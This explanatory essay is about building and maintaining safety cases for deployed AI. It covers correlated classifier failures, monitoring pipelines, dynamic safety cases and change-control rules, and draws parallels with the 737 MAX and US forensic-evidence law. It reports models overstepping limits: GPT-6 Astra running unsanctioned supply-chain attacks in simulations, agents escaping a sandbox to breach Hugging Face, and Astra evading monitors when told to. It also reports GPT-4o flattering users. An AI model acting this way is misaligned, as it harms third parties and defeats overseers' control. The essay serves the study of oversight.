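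Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's other assumptions are false. For example, the model treats time as the only way the assistant affects an attacker's chances. They say a developer can compensate by choosing conservative values, but much of the evidence that those values are conservative is expert judgement. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The developer also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem, though the one-month limit is arbitrary. In the example simulation, a universal jailbreak takes three months to push the risk over the threshold, because novices need time to complete an attempt. The developer therefore has to notice the jailbreak within two months for a one-month response to be in time.

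Some harms happen too quickly for this kind of response, and Clymer and colleagues leave them as an open problem. The coding company faces this problem because its agent can delete a database in seconds, so its monitor has to stop the command before it runs.

### When two safeguards miss the same attacks

Suppose one classifier checks requests and another checks answers, and each misses 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and report that only 1% get through. The correct calculation is

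> share that gets through = share the request classifier misses × share of those that the answer classifier also misses.

The request classifier and the answer classifier each miss 100 out of 1,000 attacks. If they fail independently, the answer classifier misses 10 of the 100 attacks that get past the request classifier, and 1% of all attacks succeed. If it misses 50 of those 100, 5% succeed. If both classifiers miss the same 100, the answer classifier stops no additional attacks and 10% succeed.

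Two classifiers are unlikely to fail independently when an attacker is trying to get past both. The attacker discards attempts that either classifier catches and keeps those that neither does. Classifiers trained on similar examples may also miss the same attacks. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a US government team first thought that the protections in ChatGPT Agent made two security flaws useless to attackers. The team then combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time.

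The best remedy is to test the safeguards together, as Clymer and colleagues do for everything except bans. A developer can also test the answer classifier on attacks that got past the request classifier, but there may be few of them. If 20 got past and the answer classifier stops them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such attacks, at 95% confidence. If the request classifier misses 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate could then be as high as 1.4%.

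When layers filter cases in sequence, their misses add up. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes such a sequence in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Probes scan the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewer model, which passes the worst to an investigating agent. If the probes miss 10% of the bad cases and the reviewer misses 10% of those it receives, the two together catch only 81% of the bad cases.

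OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. In this example, that would raise the share caught by less than half a percentage point. Internal Codex traffic and the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which avoids the problem at this step.

### Safeguards off and safeguards on

Testers often switch the safeguards off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports a test of whether the model, then unreleased, would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. It explains that the classifiers were off so that testers could measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Another model simulated the entire environment, so no real system was at risk.

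GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which puts harmful code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

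This is good evidence that a safety case for Astra can't rely on the model's own restraint in situations like these. It does not show that the released product attacks something in 29.2% of sessions. The test did not measure what share of the attacks the classifiers would stop. If they stopped 90%, the rate in these scenarios would be about 3%. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed the simulation, so its attack rate could be higher than 29.2% in a real environment.

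Test results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In AISI's scenarios, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because one model may behave better than another in everyday coding work and worse in a security exercise. A developer who cites only the Codex result therefore has no evidence about security exercises.

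AISI also switches safeguards off to measure capability. In December, it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that these results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

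In some ways, the network was easier to attack than a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no security staff to respond and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a developer could hardly use an inability argument for attacks like this one and would have to rely on safeguards instead.

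Tests run with the safeguards turned on measure the protection that users and attackers will encounter. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and had automated attackers look for new ones. Rerunning old jailbreaks shows that the developer has fixed known weaknesses. Searching for new ones reveals more about unknown weaknesses, but only to the extent that the automated attackers are as inventive as real ones.

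The coding company needs both kinds of test. Suppose its agent attempts a destructive action in 50 of every million sessions with the monitor off. The monitor must stop at least 80% of those actions to meet the limit of 10. The company can save the commands from the first test and run them through the monitor to see how many it stops. It must also run the agent with the monitor on, because an agent whose command is paused may look for another way to finish the job.

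### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has tested its monitoring on a real failure. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July evaluation from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an expanded monitoring system, which the company had tried on a recording of the agents' activity. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt them.

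That depends on whether somebody acts on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, including an alert on 27 June. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. Notifications for other traffic are sent only during working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are turned off. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is more than twice the warning time in the replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

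The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of incident. OpenAI expanded the system after studying the recorded incident, so it would have been surprising if the system had missed it. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the monitors. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors during simulated sabotage when researchers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings came mostly from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring.

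A live incident in September is more informative because OpenAI had not seen it before. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI can report only the incidents it noticed. Even if the July and September incidents were a random sample of all possible incidents, detecting two out of two would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 22%.

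OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay. METR and Redwood Research did test an earlier version of the monitoring. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If so, and if misbehaviour was as common in that traffic as in the rest, even a perfect monitor would have missed about a tenth of the misbehaviour. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the two groups found.

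The random 5% sample gives OpenAI some chance of finding misbehaviour that its probes can't recognise. If a new kind of misbehaviour occurs in 20 sessions and the probes miss them all, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those sessions reaches the reviewer. For a single disastrous session, the chance is 5%.

A developer could learn more by leaving some known incidents out when building the monitor. If it had records of five kinds of incident, it could build the monitor using four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each kind. Outside testers could also invent incidents after the developer has frozen the monitor. AISI calls the search for failures that have not occurred in earlier models an urgent and open question. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also rehearse their response before release, which would show how long people take to act on an alert.

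## Keeping the claim true after release

A safety case that is sound at release can be wrong a month later. The coding company could give its agent a new tool, train it further, or loosen the monitor because customers dislike the interruptions. Customers could rewrite their system prompts or give the agent riskier jobs. Any of these changes can invalidate a substitution step. The company can test its own changes before making them, but it learns about its customers' changes only by watching real use.

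### Changes that the tests had not covered

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

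According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed many tests, covering mathematics, coding, chat, malicious users, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of real users had also tried the update and liked it. But none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

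OpenAI had tested the parts of the update separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it thinks they caused the problem in combination. The trial with real users tested the right system under real conditions and should have been the best evidence, but it measured whether people liked the answers. One part of the update had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so approval could easily rise without the model getting better.

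Grok, xAI's chatbot, went wrong in July 2025 without any change to its weights, so checking a hash of the weights would not have revealed the problem. Late on 7 July, xAI changed the instructions for the version that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok was now instructed not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that the change had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model. It did not say in the apology what tests, if any, it had run on the new instructions.

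Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, while the finished aircraft allowed 2.5. Boeing had also extended MCAS from extreme manoeuvres to slower, normal flight, as The Columbian reports. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing never submitted the certification documents on the function's increased power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

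The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* explains that test pilots at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), learned of the March 2016 redesign because they took part in the tests it affected, but they did not tell other FAA offices. The office that oversaw Boeing's certification work found out only after the first crash, as did the office responsible for pilot training, which had let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

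Somebody other than the team making a change should decide whether it needs a new assessment. The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and Boeing had a reason to play them down. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training. AI developers face a similar temptation to call an update small. OpenAI expected its April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance.

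### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. Older industries have struggled with this too. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2008 criticism of "safety case shelf-ware", meaning cases that sit unused after approval. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases as a remedy, which engineers keep revising with data from the running system.

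*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) applies the idea to AI, using safety performance indicators from UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. When a measurement crosses its limit, software flags the claim and whatever depends on it for review. People then decide how to revise the case or restrict the system.

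They demonstrate the method on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. In such an argument, an indicator could be the best score anybody has obtained from the model on the practice attacks. If an outsider publishes a scaffold that raises the score above the limit, the developer can no longer claim that the model is too weak to help attackers.

For the coding agent, one entry could cover the share of risky sessions, those with access to a live database. With the failure rates assumed earlier, the company's claim holds only while such sessions make up less than about 1.8% of use.

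| Part of the entry | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Risky sessions make up less than 1.8% of use |
| Claim that depends on it | At most 10 destructive sessions per million |
| Indicator | The share of each day's sessions with access to a live database, taken from the tool logs |
| At 1.2% | Engineers find out which customers are behind the rise |
| At 1.5% | New customers cannot connect live databases |
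| At 1.8% | The agent can read live databases but not change them, until the company has approved a new case |

At 1.5%, the expected failure rate is about 8.5 per million, so the claim still holds. With about 33,000 sessions a day, chance alone would rarely move the daily figure by more than 0.13 percentage points. The rest of the gap between 1.5% and 1.8% gives engineers time to respond. If the share grows by 0.1 points a week, they have three weeks. A large new customer could raise the share from 1.5% to 1.8% in a day, so the last action should be automatic.

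This entry would miss a change in the agent itself. Suppose risky sessions stay at 1% of use but an update doubles their failure rate, from 500 to 1,000 per million. The overall rate rises to about 11 per million, which is over the limit, but the indicator does not change. The company needs a second entry to detect such a change, such as how often the monitor stops a destructive command. It needs a third for sessions that fit no known type, because a new use may be risky without involving a database.

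An indicator can only check an assumption that somebody has written down. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before April 2025 but had no release test for it, so a dynamic safety case built from its tests would have had no indicator for sycophancy.

### When old evidence still counts

Developers update their products too often to repeat a full assessment each time, so they need a rule for when the old evidence still applies. The EU Code of Practice has such a rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the Code and a California law, adds its own triggers. US medical-device law instead lets the regulator approve changes in advance.

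| Rule | What it accepts as similar enough | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" models | No materially different route to the harm, no higher scores than a reference model on light benchmarks, and no known difference that would raise the risk | Both models get full marks, so the benchmark cannot show that the new one is more capable |
| OpenAI's six-monthly check | Capabilities that have not materially changed, or a model that meets the EU Code's test | Behaviour changes while capabilities stay the same |
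| US change plan for medical devices | A change described in the plan that passes tests agreed in advance | The agreed tests miss a side effect of the change |

The EU Code applies its comparison to one risk at a time and requires the developer to know the reference model well. That model must either have already gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The comparison combines an equivalence warrant with an upper bound, and it is no more reliable than the light benchmarks it uses. For the coding agent, a light test would be almost useless because the agent fails so rarely.

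The Code also requires developers to update their report on a model when something materially undermines the reasons for accepting its risks. If the cause is a deliberate change, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. OpenAI's examples of such causes are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

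OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. The last exemption saves work, but customers may keep using the old model for a long time.

The exemption for unchanged capabilities is the most worrying. The GPT-4o update and the Grok instructions changed how the models tended to behave without obviously changing their capabilities. Neither case involved the harms the framework covers, which start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a model could become more willing to help with a cyberattack without becoming better at it. OpenAI may catch this with the lighter tests it sometimes runs when it updates a model.

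A numerical trigger can miss the same changes. Anthropic's 2024 policy, which it has since rewritten, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The fourfold threshold avoids disputes over what counts as "material", but a new system prompt would not count toward it because it uses no extra training.

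OpenAI's framework is more cautious about capability tests because it treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, whereas an inability argument needs an upper bound. The framework also requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If each condition had a measurement and a limit, that record would be close to a dynamic safety case.

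Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each planned change, sets out how it will retrain and test the device and what counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. A change outside the plan may require a new application.

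The law also guards against gradual drift. A manufacturer that seeks approval for a new device by showing it is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the original version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. Without such a rule, small differences can add up. If the coding company accepted every monthly update that was up to 10% worse than the last, the failure rate could triple in a year (1.1 to the power of 12 is about 3.1).

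A change plan would work well for many of the coding company's updates, such as a new default prompt or a different numerical precision. The company could rerun all 300,000 sessions for each update in little more than a day. A change plan would work poorly for a much more capable model, because nobody can list in advance all the new things the model might be able to do.

### OpenAI's three reviews

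Some developers also divide the assessment into stages before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, the model works in isolated environments without live internet access. OpenAI monitors its activity and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these environments. The evidence at this stage mostly concerns whether the model can escape, because the company does not yet trust it to behave well.

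That evidence stops being enough when OpenAI's employees start using the model, because they can connect it to the internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure (ITHome). Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises these steps.

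The alerts are probably the most useful addition, because they come from real work on real systems, with fewer people exposed if something goes wrong. They provide little evidence about misuse, because OpenAI's employees are mostly skilled and well-meaning, while some members of the public will try to use the model to harm others. Evidence about attackers therefore has to come from the outside testers.

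OpenAI has shown that it will stop when the evidence is poor. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a model got limited internet access during training, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI still sets the standards and judges whether it has met them. ITPro reports that four outside organisations will now assess its models and safeguards, with METR examining alignment and monitoring during its largest reinforcement learning run. California has sued OpenAI, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

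### Does monitoring come too late?

Critics can object that monitoring finds harm only after somebody has suffered it, and the 737 MAX crashes support this objection. After the first crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS, according to Good Morning America. The FAA told pilots how to respond and Boeing worked on a fix, but airlines kept flying the aircraft. A second crash 19 weeks after the first killed 157 people.

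By then, monitoring had detected the danger, though only after terrible loss, and had even quantified it. But before it had to decide whether to ground a popular aircraft, the FAA had not set a limit at which the fleet would stop flying. A dynamic safety case should set such a limit in advance.

A developer can also measure conditions that come before harm. Suppose the coding agent's customers become bolder and risky sessions rise from 1% to 3% of use. A company that tracks the share of risky sessions would see the rise on the first day. If it counted only destroyed databases and interrupted services, it would need about a month, and about 16 harmed customers, to show at 95% confidence that the true rate was above ten a month.

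Early warning helps only if the developer can detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm happens. OpenAI has shortened the last step with Control Room, which cuts off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a person or monitoring system must give that instruction first. OpenAI has not published how often false alarms stop a job. Frequent false alarms would tempt staff to raise the limits that trigger them until the system no longer gave useful warnings.

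Even 35 seconds is too long for the coding agent. The company can learn from monitoring after release that its safety case is out of date, but it still needs the backups and the check before each risky command to prevent the damage.

The objection is strongest for harms that nobody can accept even once, such as an engineered pandemic. A developer can still watch for warning signs, such as a new jailbreak, but cannot wait for the first disaster to learn that its safety case was wrong. Cârlan and colleagues accept this and say that for severe risks the original argument still has to be correct. A developer that has published the weights also cannot withdraw the model, so it may be unable to act on a warning after release.

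## What courts require before expert evidence is admitted

Before a jury hears expert evidence in an American federal court, the judge has to consider that a forensic laboratory can use a good method badly and that an expert can claim too much for a correct result. The main rule is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which applies to civil and criminal trials. States have their own rules, many of them similar.

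### The four parts of Rule 702

The current *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) requires a qualified witness and sets four other conditions. In an invented example, a chemist wants to testify that a driver was over the legal alcohol limit.

| Part | What the rule requires | What it means for the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact | The two sides disagree about how much the driver had drunk |
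| (b) | The testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data" | The chemist had enough blood to test, and knows when the police took it |
| (c) | The testimony is "the product of reliable principles and methods" | The method measures alcohol in blood accurately |
| (d) | The opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to this particular case | The chemist calibrated the machine, tested the right sample and claims no more than the result supports |

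Testimony can satisfy (c) and still fail (d). If the chemist forgot to calibrate the machine, studies showing that calibrated machines are accurate don't show that her result is. Testimony can also fail (c) even though the laboratory work was careful, if the method confuses alcohol with some other chemical.

The party offering the expert must prove to the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the conditions. The Supreme Court adopted this standard for questions of admissibility in 1987, but Rule 702 didn't mention it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had therefore treated the conditions as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 added the standard to the rule.

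The same amendment changed part (d). The old version required that "the expert has reliably applied" the method, while the new one concerns the expert's opinion. Suppose the alcohol limit is 0.08% and the chemist measures 0.09% with a method that can be off by 0.02 percentage points. She may have followed every step, but she can't say that the driver was certainly over the limit.

"More likely than not" is still a modest standard, especially if a judge applies it to each condition separately. A judge who is 70% sure of (c) and 70% sure of (d) could find both satisfied, but if the two doubts are independent, the chance that both hold is only 49%.

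### Daubert and the question of fit

Until 1993, many courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which required a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused birth defects in humans. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the human data.

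The Court gave judges four main questions to consider, none of which settles the matter alone. Can the method be tested? Have other scientists reviewed it? What is its error rate, and do standards govern its use? Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

The Court also required "fit", meaning that the evidence must help with the particular question in dispute. In the Court's example, astronomy can reliably establish that the moon was full on a certain night. That evidence is useful if the dispute is about how dark it was, but however reliable it is, it doesn't help decide whether somebody behaved irrationally unless there is good reason to believe that a full moon has this effect.

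Fit decided the Bendectin case when it returned to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1995. The families had to show that the drug more likely than not caused the defects. If a drug multiplies the rate of a defect by R, the share of cases among exposed children that the drug accounts for is

> (R − 1) / R.

At R = 1.5 the share is one third, and it exceeds one half only when R is above 2. The court therefore wanted statistical evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. A sound study showing a 50% increase would have shown that the drug raises the risk of birth defects, but not that it had more likely than not caused these children's defects.

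### The gap between the data and the opinion

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the difficulty was connecting the experts' studies to the plaintiff, Robert Joiner. He was an electrician who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid inside electrical transformers, some of which contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. He developed small-cell lung cancer at 37. He had smoked for about eight years and had a family history of lung cancer, but his experts thought that PCBs had contributed to the disease.

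Joiner's experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult, had been in contact with much weaker concentrations, and had a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers would not say that PCBs had caused the deaths they found. Another found an increase too small to be statistically significant, and a third didn't mention PCBs. The fourth followed people in Japan who had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens, including toxic rice oil they had eaten.

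In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude the expert's opinion. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and needn't accept the expert's word that the data and the opinion are connected. This went further than *Daubert*, which had told judges to focus on an expert's methods and not on the conclusions. The Court acknowledged in *Joiner* that methods and conclusions are hard to separate.

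Justice Stevens disagreed about how to treat the studies. He thought the trial judge had been wrong to reject them one at a time, because scientists often draw a conclusion from many pieces of evidence when no single piece would be enough. He was right that weak studies with different flaws can be persuasive together. But animal studies that all use infant mice and enormous doses share a flaw, and adding more of them wouldn't show what happens to an adult at a low dose.

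### PCAST's two kinds of validity

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, published a report on forensic methods that compare features such as fingerprints, bullet marks, bite marks and DNA. The report distinguished two kinds of validity and matched them to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702.

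*Foundational validity* corresponds to (c). Studies must show that the method gives repeatable, reproducible and accurate results, with error rates that somebody has measured and that suit the intended use. *Validity as applied* corresponds to (d), and PCAST's requirements for it come to four:

- The examiner has demonstrated proficiency, by getting the right answers in tests where somebody else knew them.
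- The examiner actually followed the method in this case, and the notes are available for others to check.
- The examiner states the error rates from the studies and claims nothing stronger.
- The samples in those studies are relevant to the case. A low error rate on clear fingerprints doesn't carry over to a smudged fragment.

A proficiency test can itself be a poor measure of proficiency. PCAST noted that the head of one company supplying such tests had openly said forensic laboratories preferred easy ones.

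PCAST's review of firearms evidence shows how much study design matters. Examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. Many older studies reported very few errors, but every questioned bullet in them came from one of the guns in the test, so examiners could find some answers by elimination. PCAST found only one suitable study, by the Ames Laboratory, in which 218 examiners judged each pair separately and the right answer could be "no match".

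The examiners reached a definite conclusion on 1,443 pairs from different guns and wrongly declared a match in 22, or 1 in 66, with a 95% upper limit of 1 in 46. They called another 735 pairs inconclusive. Counting those as comparisons without an error lowers the rate to 1 in 99, but an examiner could then lower the rate just by calling more pairs inconclusive. PCAST excluded the inconclusive pairs, which seems right if the question is how far a jury can trust a declared match. PCAST judged that a single study wasn't enough for foundational validity, and that if courts admitted the evidence anyway, they should hear these error rates.

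### The dispute over the report

Prosecutors reacted angrily, and the National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of trying to take over the courts' job. The FBI objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria for validity and overlooked published research. Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt its recommendations on admissibility. Forensic bodies also objected to PCAST's heavy reliance on "black-box" studies, which test examiners on samples with known answers and score only their conclusions. They thought training, experience and other kinds of research should count too.

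PCAST had already addressed the first complaint by leaving the legal decision to judges. It argued that judges need to know whether a method is scientifically valid before they can decide whether it is reliable, and that scientists should determine its validity.

PCAST answered the other complaints in an addendum in January 2017. It had asked its critics for studies it had missed, and the Justice Department replied that it had none to add. PCAST also maintained that neither experience nor good professional practice can replace measurements of accuracy. This is convincing, because examiners in real cases seldom learn for certain whether they were right, and a conviction doesn't confirm a match that helped produce it.

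In a January 2021 statement, the Justice Department made the better objection that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. The Ames results support this, since five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. An average of 1 in 66 overstates the error rate of most of the examiners and greatly understates that of those five. But this is a reason to measure the error rate of the examiner or laboratory in question as well. A jury that hears no error rate may assume that it is close to zero.

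*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* reports that Eric Lander, a co-chair of the PCAST project, also asked the evidence rules committee whether it could write a note setting standards for forensic testimony. Notes can only accompany an amendment, so Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" and attach the note to that, but it could not. The official note to the 2023 amendment, quoted by JD Supra, includes some of what he wanted. It says forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty when a method is subjective and so open to error.

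### Software for mixed DNA

When several people have touched an object, a laboratory may have to work out whether a suspect's DNA is in the mixture. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument displays it as a row of peaks, each representing a particular variant of a stretch of DNA. If there are only a few cells to copy, some of a person's peaks may be missing. Copying also creates small false peaks, and stray DNA can add others.

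Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele consider many combinations of people's DNA and calculate how well each would explain the peaks. The result is a likelihood ratio:

> probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability if somebody unknown contributed instead.

The calculation depends partly on the laboratory. Peak heights vary with the chemical kit, the number of copying cycles and the instrument, and the laboratory also chooses how small a peak to count. STRmix needs settings that reflect these differences. Forensic guidelines therefore call for two rounds of testing. In *developmental validation*, testers, usually the developer, check that the program works in principle and find its limits. In *internal validation*, each laboratory tests the program on its own equipment with its own settings, using mixtures whose contributors it knows.

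The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, tells judges to also look at the inputs the analyst specified. It expects laboratories to have established standards for using the software and to keep validating it.

PCAST found these programs foundationally valid only within limits. For mixtures of three people, the studies supported them if the person of interest had supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount was above the method's minimum. PCAST expected these limits to widen as researchers tested harder mixtures. In the addendum, it said that likelihood ratios are mathematically sound, but that using one requires assumptions about DNA profiles, and those assumptions need testing.

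### Hillary: a laboratory that had not tested the software

In October 2011, somebody killed 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Nick Hillary, a former boyfriend of the boy's mother, and hoped to link him to DNA from under the boy's fingernails. The DNA-analysis program TrueAllele had not produced a match they could use, so they turned to another program, STRmix. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, analysed data from the New York State Police laboratory.

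That laboratory had not internally validated STRmix. In August 2016, Judge Felix Catena excluded the results for that reason, without anyone having to show that they were wrong. He noted that Buckleton had acknowledged the missing validation. Evidence that STRmix worked with other laboratories' equipment did not establish how it would perform on this laboratory's data, and Buckleton's expertise could not substitute for validation there. Hillary was acquitted the next month.

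New York still follows the *Frye* test, so the decision didn't apply Rule 702. The reasoning is nevertheless very close to part (d).

### Gissantaner: a laboratory whose tests were in dispute

*United States v. Gissantaner* is a harder case because the laboratory had done its own validation and the two sides disagreed about whether it was good enough. Police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner, a convicted felon, could not legally possess it. The Michigan State Police laboratory found DNA from three people on the gun and used STRmix to analyse it. The third person had supplied about 7% of the DNA, the equivalent of eight or nine cells. STRmix compared Gissantaner's DNA with this third profile and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1, meaning that the laboratory's results were 49 million times as probable if he had contributed DNA as if he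 had not.

That doesn't mean the odds of his guilt were 49 million to 1. Someone who first put the chance that his DNA was on the gun at one in a million should now put the odds at about 49 to 1. Writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) also points out that the DNA could have reached the gun without his touching it, perhaps after he shook hands with his roommate.

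The trial judge, Janet Neff, appointed two experts. Both considered STRmix reliable in general, but one thought it unreliable as applied to this sample. Neff excluded the evidence. According to the Federal Judicial Center, she found that the laboratory had done limited validation on comparable samples and gave analysts little guidance on very small amounts of DNA in complex mixtures.

In March 2021, the Sixth Circuit reversed her decision. It considered the method and its application separately. On the method, Sutton cited more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and its use by over 45 laboratories. In one study, STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of about 300,000 people known not to have contributed, and most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios.

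On the application, the laboratory had followed national guidelines, and the analyst had begun training more than a year earlier. It had also tested small contributions like the one on the gun:

| Sample | Share of the DNA | Amount of DNA (picograms) |
|---|---|---|
| The gun | 7% | 49 |
| One validation mixture | 4% | Not given |
| Another validation mixture | Not given | 26 |
| Mixture made in the laboratory, from the supplementary data | 3.2% | 32 |
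| Sample from an earlier criminal case, from the supplementary data | 4% | 10 |

The laboratory had clearly tested harder samples than this one, which answers the claim that it had no relevant validation. But the table doesn't show how well STRmix performed on them. The supplementary data left out the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates, so a judge could see that the laboratory had run the tests but couldn't tell what error rate they implied. The sample from an earlier case is also weaker evidence than a laboratory mixture, because nobody can be quite as certain who contributed to it.

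Sutton treats the missing figures as a matter for cross-examination. He writes that Rule 702 "does not require unstinting perfection in presenting test results". The government had offered more data, which Neff had declined. The FBI's own peer-reviewed validation covered similarly small amounts, as did a compilation from 31 laboratories, and Gissantaner had produced no study showing that STRmix failed at these levels. These are reasonable grounds for admitting the evidence, though the last comes close to shifting the government's burden of proving reliability onto the defendant.

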